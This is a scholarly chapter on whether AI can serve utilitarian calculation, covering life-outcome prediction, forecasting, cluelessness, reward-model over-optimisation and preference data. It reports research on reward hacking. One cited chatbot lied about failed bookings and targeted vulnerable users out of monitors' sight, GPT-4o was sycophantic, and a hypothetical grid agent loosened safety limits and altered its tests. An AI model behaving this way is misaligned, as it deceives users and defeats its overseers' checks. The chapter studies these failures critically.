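The best R-squared was about 0.2 for the child's school grades and the family's material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes (the child's perseverance, eviction, and the main caregiver's job loss and participation in job training). Typical errors were only about 11% and 3% smaller, respectively, than those from guessing the average. A simple regression on three facts about the mother and an earlier measure of the outcome did almost as well. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. Real forecasting would have been harder still, because the teams could learn from the outcomes of other children who had already turned 15.

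Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, argued that more detailed data would change this. They turned the Danish government's records of diagnoses, jobs, incomes and addresses into a sequence of events for each of about six million people. They then trained life2vec, a network of the kind that processes sentences, on these sequences. In predicting which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years, it scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This was 11% better than the older methods they tried.

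Savcisens and colleagues are generous in concluding that accurate predictions about individuals are possible. The score is a kind of correlation, and its square is about 0.17. By that rough comparison, life2vec accounted for about as much of the variation in deaths as the best team did for grades. The researchers also predicted people's answers to four personality questions. The question closest to wellbeing asked whether people felt cheerful and optimistic on most days, and life2vec did not predict the answers significantly better than an older type of network.

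*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in the Netherlands in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some models used a detailed survey, and others used government registers covering the whole population. The table gives each model's F1 score for identifying the people who had a child.

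| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | 1,382 | About 6 million |
| Regression on basic demographic facts | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Regression on stated plans to have a child | 0.64 | – |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

A life2vec-style model and a language model trained on written-out life histories both scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly below a set of decision trees. The best register model found 64% of the people who had a child, but 45% of those it picked did not have one. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raised the survey model's scores. But when Sivak and colleagues tested the survey and register models on the same people, the register model still did no better, despite being trained on millions of entries.

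People's stated plans predicted outcomes better than nearly all the state's records about them combined. Only 38% of the survey models beat the regression on stated plans. Earlier answers about satisfaction were similarly informative. Adding more people to the training data would not help much, because the register model improved very little beyond about 100,000 cases.

To estimate the ceiling on prediction, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and luck. Luck included whether a couple trying for a child conceived in a given month, whether the pregnancy lasted, and whether contraception failed. The best model for the registers fell 0.41 points short of a perfect score, and this kind of luck explains at most 0.12 of those points. The rest reflects poor data, poor methods or other chance events, and we can't tell from the contest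 how much each contributes.

### Why lives resist prediction

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, returned to 40 of the American families and interviewed them, mostly choosing children whose grades had been much better or worse than the best model predicted. They organise what they heard with a standard formula:

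$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]-\hat f(X))^2\big]$$

X is everything recorded about a child, Y is the actual outcome and f̂(X) is the prediction. The first term on the right is the *irreducible error*, the variation in outcomes among children whose records are identical. The second is the *learning error*, the distance between the prediction and the average outcome for such children.

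Several causes of irreducible error came up in the interviews. One boy, whom the researchers call Charles, reported an average grade of 1.75 out of 4 when the model had predicted 3.15. He was attending an online school that term and had moved to the basement, where he played video games. Data collected at age nine could not have included these changes. A girl called Lola did better than predicted, apparently thanks to grandparents and an elderly neighbour who didn't appear in the data. Another girl had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest available answer, but the relationship was far worse than that suggests.

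Recording more about each child reduces the first error but can increase the second. If an expert picks the 1,000 most promising variables and allows each pair to interact, the model has 500,500 numbers to estimate from data on only 2,121 children. Lundberg and colleagues therefore expect such predictions to stay poor. But interviews are weak evidence about causes, because people who know the outcome can usually find something that explains it. The "irreducible" error is also irreducible only with these records. Weekly messages from Charles's school might have revealed the problem in time.

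For a utilitarian, how much the unpredictability of individual lives matters depends on the decision. Utilitarians add up expected utilities, so a council considering a tutoring scheme for every pupil needs only the average effect. If a randomised trial shows that tutoring raises grades by 0.2 points on average, the council can multiply that by the number of pupils to estimate the total gain, without knowing how each pupil's life will turn out. Lundberg and colleagues likewise note that researchers can estimate group averages well even when individuals vary greatly. Unpredictability matters much more if the council can afford only ten tutors and has to guess which children would benefit most.

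### Simulated people

Experiments measure effects directly, but they are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical. A language model that could predict their results would be more useful to a utilitarian than a wellbeing predictor.

A fair test would use experiments published after the model's training ended, so that it couldn't have memorised the results. The tester would describe each experiment to the model, ask it how people would answer under each condition, and compare the predicted difference between conditions with the measured one.

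Even a high correlation between predicted and measured effects would not show that a model gets the size of effects right, because the correlation would be the same if the model doubled every prediction. Someone choosing between two messages only needs to know which works better, but a utilitarian comparing a message with a swimming pool needs to know the size of each effect. Experiments that measured only survey answers might also be a poor guide to how a policy would affect people over ten years.

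A *digital twin* is a simulation of one particular person, such as a language model that has read a long interview with her. Its accuracy can mislead, as it did in the Danish survey where nearly everyone was content. If 90% of people agree with a statement, a twin that always answers "agree" will be right 90% of the time without containing any information about the person it represents. A better test is whether the differences between twins match the differences between the people they represent.

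The evidence on predicting individuals gives reason for caution. On the American survey of attitudes mentioned earlier, the best language model only matched a lookup based on demographic group. In the Dutch contest, a language model trained on life histories did slightly worse than decision trees. A twin built from someone's own words would have more information than one built from a general description, but it would still have to predict what an act changes as well as what the person already thinks.

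### Forecasting public events

AI systems have become much better at forecasting public events. In the usual tests, a system reads the news and assigns a probability to a future event, such as a government restricting the construction of data centres. Because nobody knows the outcome yet, it can't be in the system's training data.

Metaculus (2026), a platform where people forecast such events, launched a continuous test of AI systems in February. Its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI at that point, but it projected that AI would overtake the wider community of users by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had matched *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records, on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus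 Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved, urges some caution about both results. Parity on ForecastBench means that the difference between AI and skilled humans was too small to distinguish from chance, which doesn't show that they are equal. The essay also describes tournament results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict contests. Still, the author has changed his mind since writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He now thinks subjective judgement matters less than he had believed, because a machine can do in half an hour the research that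 would take him a week.

A utilitarian would ask these systems different questions from the ones in tournaments, such as questions that call for a *conditional forecast*, the probability of one event if another happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* sets out the differences, drawing on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute. When the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The staff expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best humans.

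Even a perfect conditional forecast may not give the effect of an act. As with the swimmers, a correlation may mislead: the economy may be more likely to do badly the year after the Democrats win an election, but perhaps only because a bad economy helped them win. The essay suggests asking an AI system about many combinations of circumstances, so that it can compare cases that differ only in who won. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which are far too many to ask a person about but easy to put to a machine. However, omitting a relevant cause from the list would bias all 1,024 answers.

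Causal forecasts are difficult to test because researchers can't rerun events such as elections. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and play on as many times as they like. This should show whether AI systems can, in principle, tell causes from coincidences. A system that learns to do this in a game with fixed rules could still fail to do it in a real country.

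There is even less evidence about long-range forecasts. Tournament questions usually resolve within months, and the essay identifies only one helpful study of forecasts over 25 years, which tested only humans. Ideally, researchers would train an AI system without any knowledge of recent history and ask it to predict what came next. The usual methods have also failed in at least one important field, AI progress. Leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated its speed every year, possibly because they start from how often things happened in the past and adjust only slightly.

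### Consequences that nobody can foresee

Even much better forecasting would not answer an objection that the philosopher James Lenman made in 2000. Almost any act affects who will exist. If a badly parked car delays a couple by a few minutes, they may conceive a different child. That child will delay other people, and after enough generations the whole population may be different. Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who, out of compassion, spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendants include Hitler. Judged by all its consequences, sparing her may have been a terrible act, although the bandit could not have known. Lenman argues that the effects we can foresee are a tiny part of the total and are therefore a poor basis for deciding what to do.

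One reply, that the effects of an act fade like ripples in a pond, is true of many effects but not of changes in who exists, which multiply with each generation.

A better reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation. Sparing the woman might lead to a tyrant, but so might killing her, and the bandit has no reason to think either more likely. Suppose that an act's foreseeable effects are 1 unit better than those of the alternative, and that the unforeseeable difference follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1,000. The act then has only a 50.04% chance of turning out better, but its expected advantage is still 1 unit, and the utilitarian formula uses expected value. Lenman objects that having no evidence either way is different from having evidence that the chances are equal. This is a fair criticism of treating ignorance as a measured probability,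 but it leaves open what else the bandit should assume.

In 2016, the philosopher Hilary Greaves defended this reply for cases like the bandit's, which she calls *simple cluelessness*. But she argued that many important decisions involve *complex cluelessness*, where we have reasons to expect large long-run effects in both directions. Saving children from malaria, for example, affects the future size of the population, partly because parents may choose to have fewer children when more survive. Population size affects economic growth, the climate and political stability. These reasons don't mirror each other as the bandit's possibilities do, so they don't cancel. If the foreseeable advantage is 1 and reasonable estimates of the average long-run difference run from −10 to +10, the total could be anywhere from −9 to +11, and we can't use the formula to decide which act is better until someone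 picks an estimate.

Some philosophers reply that a rational person must pick one estimate, however tentatively, and act on it. This always produces a decision, but two equally well-informed people could reach opposite decisions because of estimates that neither could defend. Others recommend acts whose long-run effects seem more clearly good, such as preventing human extinction. That narrows the range of estimates only for someone who already believes that the long future would be good on balance and that the preventive measure would work.

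A third reply is that utilitarianism defines what makes an act right and was never meant as a method for deciding what to do. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, notes that Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick treated their principle as a standard and not as a strict procedure. This reply may save the theory, but anyone who accepts it gives up on calculating the right act.

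Machine learning could reduce complex cluelessness where the disagreement is about facts people can still observe. Good causal studies can show how family size responds when fewer children die, which might narrow the range of −10 to +10. Machine learning can't do the same for effects several centuries away, because a system learns to forecast by comparing its forecasts with what happened, and nobody now alive will be able to make that comparison.

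### The size of the sum

Even someone who could foresee every outcome would face an enormous calculation. The AI Safety Book cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's estimate that the psychological present lasts about three seconds. At that length, a life of seventy years contains about half a billion waking moments, and eight billion such lives contain about 4 × 10¹⁸. A computer that scored a billion moments a second would need more than 120 years to score them all, and would have to start again for each possible outcome.

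Sampling removes most of this difficulty. If the pleasantness of moments has a standard deviation of 2 points, a random sample of a million moments gives the average to within about 0.002 points, however many moments there are. But sampling error would hide small effects on everyone. To detect a policy that raised the average by 0.0001 points, researchers would need to sample about three billion moments with the policy and three billion without it. Such an effect is too small for anyone to notice, but over 4 × 10¹⁸ moments it adds up to 400 trillion points, and a strict utilitarian would have to count it.

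Stenseke examines a different difficulty, that of finding the best combination of acts. He first assumes a perfect oracle that instantly gives the value of any plan. Choosing one act from a list of *n* then takes only *n* questions, so comparing a library, a pool and a car park is easy. But acts affect each other, so a pool and a bus route together may do more good than the sum of what each would do alone. If the council can choose one or more of *n* acts, it has 2ⁿ − 1 plans to ask about. With four acts, there are 15 plans, or 64 if the order matters. At a billion questions a second, checking every subset would take about 37 years for 60 acts and about 40 trillion years for 100.

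Without the oracle, the council also has to work out the probabilities. Researchers often represent causes and effects as a network in which each event has a probability that depends on the events leading to it. Calculating the exact probability of an event in an arbitrary network is *NP-hard*. Computer scientists believe this means that, whatever method is used, the time needed in the worst cases grows impractically fast as the network gets larger. Planning with incomplete information is even harder. If the plan has to cover an endless future, finding the best one is *undecidable*, which means that no program can solve every case.

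Stenseke points out that even approximating the optimum is often hard. For example, approximating probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard. He also describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any unwatched child may be getting into trouble. For the general form of this problem, no efficient method is likely to guarantee a plan even roughly as good as the best one.

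But these results concern the worst cases, and many real problems are easier. When causes form a simple chain, each depending only on the one before, a computer can calculate the probabilities quickly. It can also approximate them efficiently in networks that contain no probabilities close to zero. Stenseke accepts this, but warns that a simplified network may leave out the connections that matter. A utilitarian concerned about rare catastrophes, for example, cannot safely exclude probabilities close to zero.

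Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That follows if a perfect machine must find the best act in every possible case, but no human adviser meets that standard either. Approximation answers the practical objection when a council wants a plan better than the ones it already has, because the council can search for as long as it likes and keep the best plan it finds. However, it usually can't learn how much better the best possible plan would have been. Mistakes in the probabilities and utilities that the council supplies will also affect the search, and a faster computer will not correct them.

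## What happens when a learned score is maximised

Suppose the council's software can draw up thousands of plans and give each one a learned utility score. The plan with the highest score will tend to be good, but its score will also tend to be too high. The more plans the software compares, the more likely it is to have scored one of them far too high. Errors in forecasting a plan's effects cause the same problem. Utility here means satisfied preference, except where a system measures pleasure or reported satisfaction.

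### How a search selects errors

Let a plan's score *s* be its true value *x* plus an error *e*. Suppose that *x* and *e* are independent and that both follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The scores are then right on average across all plans, but for a plan with a particular score,

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathrm{Var}(e)} = \frac{s}{2}$$

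A plan that scores 6 is worth 3 on average, and the rest is error. The council will be disappointed, but it chose sensibly, because plans with higher scores are still better on average.

Other kinds of error do more damage. Suppose the score is exactly right for 999 in every 1,000 plans, but the other falls in a gap in the training data and scores 10 although it is worth nothing. The table shows what the council can expect from the highest-scoring plan.

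| Plans compared | Bell-curve errors: top score | Bell-curve errors: true value | Rare large errors: true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

On random pairs of plans, the score with bell-curve errors ranks the better plan higher 75% of the time, and the score with rare errors does so 99.9% of the time. Yet the council's choice eventually becomes worthless if it maximises the more accurate score, but keeps improving if it maximises the other. The usual accuracy tests for reward models therefore can't show whether a score is safe to maximise.

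### Experiments on over-optimisation

Beyond some point, raising the learned score lowers the true one. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. Measuring it requires knowing the true score, and collecting enough human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model chose the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these choices. They then used a small model's scores to improve a chatbot's answers, either by generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one or by reinforcement learning, which trains the chatbot itself to score higher.

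The gold score typically rose at first and then fell, although the small model's score kept rising. When the researchers picked the best of many answers, the gain in the gold score followed a simple formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here *d* measures how far the chatbot's behaviour has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β come from the data. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

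Larger reward models did better and had a smaller β. If α stays the same, halving β doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from maximising the score, but its gain peaked at about the same distance.

Independent bell-curve errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors a higher score always means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The gap that may matter most to a utilitarian is between what annotators mark as better and what they really want, and Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment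 leaves it out.

The models in that experiment are now old, but later work has found the same pattern in newer methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that one of the 2022 formulas also fits methods that train a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not eliminate over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds over-optimisation in all the main ways of using preference data.

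The 2022 study could not find a clean rule for how much extra data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

*M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The log *M* appears because *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* answers, and a developer who knows nothing about the other answers can expect only an average result from them. The gain therefore can't exceed the gain from the best of those 2*M* answers, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

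In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak scores closely, though for the smallest reward models plain log *M* fitted about as well. If the gain is proportional to √log *M*, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40%, and doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule on human preferences or on chatbots trained by reinforcement learning. They also used the gold score to locate each peak, and a developer working with real people doesn't have that score.

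### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT four days after starting to release it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used memory and included newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so the new signal probably increased the flattery further.

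OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, so that night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

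The diagnosis is tentative, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and describes no experiment that separates their effects. But it is easy to see why the user trial failed. OpenAI judged the update partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same measure it had just added to the training, so the trial couldn't show whether the model had learned to win clicks at users' expense.

### Raising the score by changing the person

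Utility depends on a person's mind, which a system can change by talking to them, whereas a system that maximises a farm's harvest can't change how much a tonne weighs. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which an AI system's actions can alter people's preferences as well as their circumstances.

In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. The first time a system shows him one, he rates the experience at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment, the total returns to zero after two conspiracy theories and rises by 100 with each one after that, so over any longer period the system scores highest by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning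 to maximise engagement come close to optimising this objective.

A developer could instead judge everything by Bob's original preferences. This protects him here, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would act to keep him one. A therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a client with unhealthy habits of thought might encourage those habits, even if the client would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. Each either rewards influence that people might not want or is so cautious that the system may do nothing in many situations.

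The numbers alone don't show which kinds of influence are bad. If we replace the conspiracy theories with music lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the same numbers describe something most parents would welcome. A hedonistic utilitarian would say that converting Bob is right if it really makes him happier and harms nobody else. Someone who defines utility as satisfied preference has to decide which of Bob's preferences count before applying the formula.

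Some experimental evidence suggests that training on feedback teaches systems to influence people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small chatbot on the approval of simulated users. Within a few rounds it learned harmful ways of winning approval. When its attempt to book a ticket failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded, or suggested that the trip was a bad idea. It also encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In one experiment, only 2% of the users rewarded such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and behaved normally with nearly everyone else, so a developer checking a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the problem.

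The study shows that a few users who reward manipulation could be enough to teach a model to manipulate. However, other language models played the users, and the user descriptions made the vulnerable ones easy to identify, for example by calling them gullible or dependent. The study therefore doesn't measure how often real users would reward manipulation.

*Wireheading* is the extreme case. The term comes from experiments in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. If a system's only goal were the highest possible reading on Edgeworth's hedonimeter, its best plan might be to stimulate everyone's brain directly. The pleasure would be real and the reading correct, so a hedonistic utilitarian couldn't object that the instrument had failed. She could object that people in that state can't feed themselves or raise children, unless machines did that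 work for them. Many people would still refuse the stimulation, as they would refuse the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary machine that supplies any experience they like, and they take this as evidence that pleasure isn't all that matters.

If the score is based on survey answers, a system could raise it without making anyone happier, by teaching people to choose higher numbers or making them afraid to choose low ones. A hedonist would call this a measurement error. Perfect measurement would prevent it, but would not weaken the case for direct brain stimulation.

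### Engagement and considered judgement

Social media companies have maximised learned scores for years. Their ranking software predicts which posts each user will click on, reply to or linger over, and puts those first. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking with what users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The participants read the tweets in random order, reported how each made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

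| Measure | Twitter's ranking compared with most recent tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt | +0.12 |
| Wanting more such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting more such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter had found in its own trials that people spent more time on the site with this ranking. People's behaviour barely matched their stated wishes on tweets in general, and conflicted with them on political tweets. Engagement is therefore some evidence of what people want, but a system that maximises it will also select the tweets for which it is most misleading.

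Milli and colleagues then reranked about twenty tweets for each person by whether that person had wanted more like them. The new top ten contained less anger than Twitter's and made people happier, partly because it removed tweets from their political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may want a one-sided feed even after thinking about it, so replacing clicks with stated wishes changes the errors without removing them. An answer given moments after reading a tweet is also only slightly more reflective than a click.

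*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports that ranking by stated preference could also improve news feeds for young American adults. The study's participants thought platforms keep ranking by engagement because it serves the platforms' interests.

### Limits on the search

Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from a trusted baseline, such as the chatbot before this training. The system then maximises

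$$\text{learned score} - \lambda \times \text{KL divergence from the baseline}$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This keeps the system near behaviour for which the score is fairly reliable, at the cost of ruling out very good acts that are far from the baseline. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked no better than simply stopping the training early, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings.

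*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable system needs some such limit if it pursues a fixed score for outcomes, the kind of score the utilitarian formula uses. Its example is an agent that runs a power grid and loses points for every outage. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the grid still passes its tests. Engineers can correct any one flaw in the score once they discover it, but there are too many possible flaws to find in advance.

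Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed score is safe to maximise only if it contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but reward models are useful because similar outcomes tend to have similar values. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. They also prove what they call Goldilocks' law, that with the right amount of optimisation even a very limited score can improve on the baseline. The proof shows that such a score and amount exist but doesn't give developers a way to find them.

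A utilitarian has no reason to value the baseline for its own sake. She can accept the penalty to guard against errors in the score, but the act she chooses then depends on λ, which doesn't measure anybody's utility.

Allowing for uncertainty fits better with the original formula. Suppose a familiar plan scores 4 with an error variance of 0.25, and an unusual plan scores 6 with an error variance of 4. If the true values of plans average 0 with a variance of 1, the earlier equation gives an expected value of 3.2 for the familiar plan and 1.2 for the unusual one. Choosing the familiar plan still maximises expected utility, and does so better than taking the scores at face value. A deliberately pessimistic developer might lower the scores further, giving up some expected utility for safety.

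It is hard to know how uncertain a score is. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists uncertainty estimates among the remedies that researchers have tried. One way to estimate uncertainty is to measure the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, as Wang proposes for hard choices. This multiplies the computation needed for training and can't reveal an error that all the models share. If most annotators like flattery, every model will reward it and the estimated uncertainty will be low. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of a 2023 paper that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

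Developers can also collect judgements of the system's new behaviour as it changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final gold score by β*d* log *k*, assuming that each round follows the same curve as the one before. The extra rounds would not reduce the ordinary noise in the scores, and each would need new annotations.

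This approach still aims to maximise utility, using a score that improves along the way. It works best when people's preferences stay the same while the system learns them. If the system has changed those preferences, the new judgements come from the people it has changed. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, will approve of what happened to him. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained received fresh feedback in every round, and they learned to manipulate from that feedback.

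A more modest approach is to use the score as a minimum standard. In the example with rare large errors, suppose the council accepts any plan that scores above 2 and picks one at random. About 4% of the accepted plans are worthless, and their average true value is 2.3, however many plans the software compares. Always taking the top-scoring plan out of 10,000 gives a value of about 0. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a similar rule in 2016 for a system she called a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top fraction of its options. However, the council usually misses the best plan, which would have been worth 3.9 out of 10,000 plans if the scores had been free of error. The rule is also too risky if a bad plan could be disastrous, since the council would pick one about once in 24 decisions.

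A council that uses a floor may get more utility than one that maximises the score. A utilitarian could defend the floor on those grounds, but she would need some idea of how often the score is badly wrong, which she can't get from the score itself.

People can also use a score as a warning to look more closely. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when they are hard to measure and user trials look good. Closer checking takes time and delays some harmless updates, and people still have to make the final judgement. A warning also loses its value if developers train a system to avoid setting it off. When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter out problematic conversations before each round of training, the chatbot sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation. Mixing standard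 safety examples into the training improved its results on safety tests but hardly reduced the harm to its simulated users.

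## The choices made in the training data

The council relies on the judgements in the training data whether it maximises a learned score or only treats the score as a warning. Someone has to decide whose judgements to collect, what to ask, which options to show and what to do when people disagree. Each of these decisions settles a moral question as well as a technical one, though developers usually treat them as technical.

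Suppose the council hires a developer to train a reward model on residents' comparisons of plans for the plot of land. Utility here means satisfied preference.

### Who judges

Suppose 30% of a town's residents are over 65, and 80% of them prefer a library to a pool. Only 40% of younger residents do, so 52% of the town prefers the library. A developer recruits residents through a website to annotate data for a reward model, but only 10% of those who sign up are over 65. As a result, only 44% of the annotators prefer the library, so the reward model scores the pool higher.

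The developer could correct this by counting each older annotator's choices almost four times as heavily as a younger one's. That assumes that older people who use the website make similar choices to those who don't, and that every resident deserves an equal say. The council might prefer to give more weight to people who would use the building, or to neighbours who would hear the noise, and no statistical test can show which weighting is right.

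In 2023, Lambert and colleagues listed related questions that developers had left open: whether paid annotators follow their instructions or their own values, whether judging many examples in a row changes what people prefer, and how many annotators it takes to represent a population.

Health services faced this problem long before language models existed. Many of them compare treatments by *quality-adjusted life years*, in which a year of full health counts as 1 and death as 0. To value a year of blindness, researchers can ask people to compare blindness with a gamble. Someone who finds it exactly as good as a 60% chance of full health and a 40% chance of death gives it a utility of 0.6. Sighted people tend to rate blindness low, partly because they imagine having to relearn how to do everything. People who have been blind for years have already relearned these things and may rate it much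 higher, say at 0.9.

Suppose a health service can afford either to restore two people's sight for ten years or to extend one blind person's life by ten years.

| Who rates blindness | Restoring two people's sight | Extending one blind person's life |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people (0.6) | 8 | 6 |
| Blind people (0.9) | 2 | 9 |

The choice of raters reverses the decision. Sighted people's rating of blindness also makes ten more years for a blind person worth 6 when the same years for a sighted person are worth 10, which many people consider discriminatory. Blind people's rating nearly closes that gap but leaves little reason to pay for cures. Blind people know better what blindness is like, though someone blind from birth can't say from experience what sight would add. More data seems unlikely to settle whose rating to use, because both groups may be reporting their preferences accurately.

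### What the annotators are asked

A resident who can't swim might prefer the library for himself, think the pool would be better for the town, and expect most of his neighbours to want the pool. His answer depends on which of these the developer asks about. The wellbeing functions described earlier differ in this way. Annotators judged written situations by how pleasant the narrator would find them, but judged video clips by how pleasant other workers would find them.

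The utilitarian formula adds up each person's own gain, so the total is wrong if people report someone else's gain as theirs. Suppose the pool would bring Cara 4 units of utility and the library would bring Dan 6. Ann and Ben have no stake in either, but they are fond of Cara and report her gain as their own. The pool then wins by 12 to 6, because Cara's gain is counted three times. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called preferences about what other people get *external preferences* and objected to counting them. But a developer who excludes them loses the only evidence about residents who can't answer for themselves, such as small children.

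A common standard for chatbots is that replies should be helpful, honest and harmless. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that many researchers adopt this standard, or a dataset built on it, without asking whether it captures the values they want. The standard doesn't specify who should be helped. For example, a reply that shows a landlord how to evict a tenant helps the landlord but not the tenant, who isn't part of the conversation.

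### Which options they see

Five residents can represent the earlier town, where a reward model ranked the pool first although 60% of people preferred the library. Ann, Ben and Cara rank the library first, the pool second and the car park third. Dan and Eve rank the pool first, the car park second and the library third. The pool has a Borda score, or average win rate against the other two options, of 70%, compared with 60% for the library.

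The developer can change this result by adding near-identical versions of one plan, without changing any resident's preferences. The table assumes that residents split evenly between these versions.

| Options shown | Library's average win rate | Pool's average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One of each | 60% | 70% |
| Four car parks | 60% | 88% |
| Four pools | 60% | 58% |
| Four libraries | 54% | 52% |

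The pool leads because of comparisons with the car park, which everyone likes less. Adding car parks makes those comparisons more common, and adding pools or libraries makes them rarer. The library wins once there are four versions of the pool.

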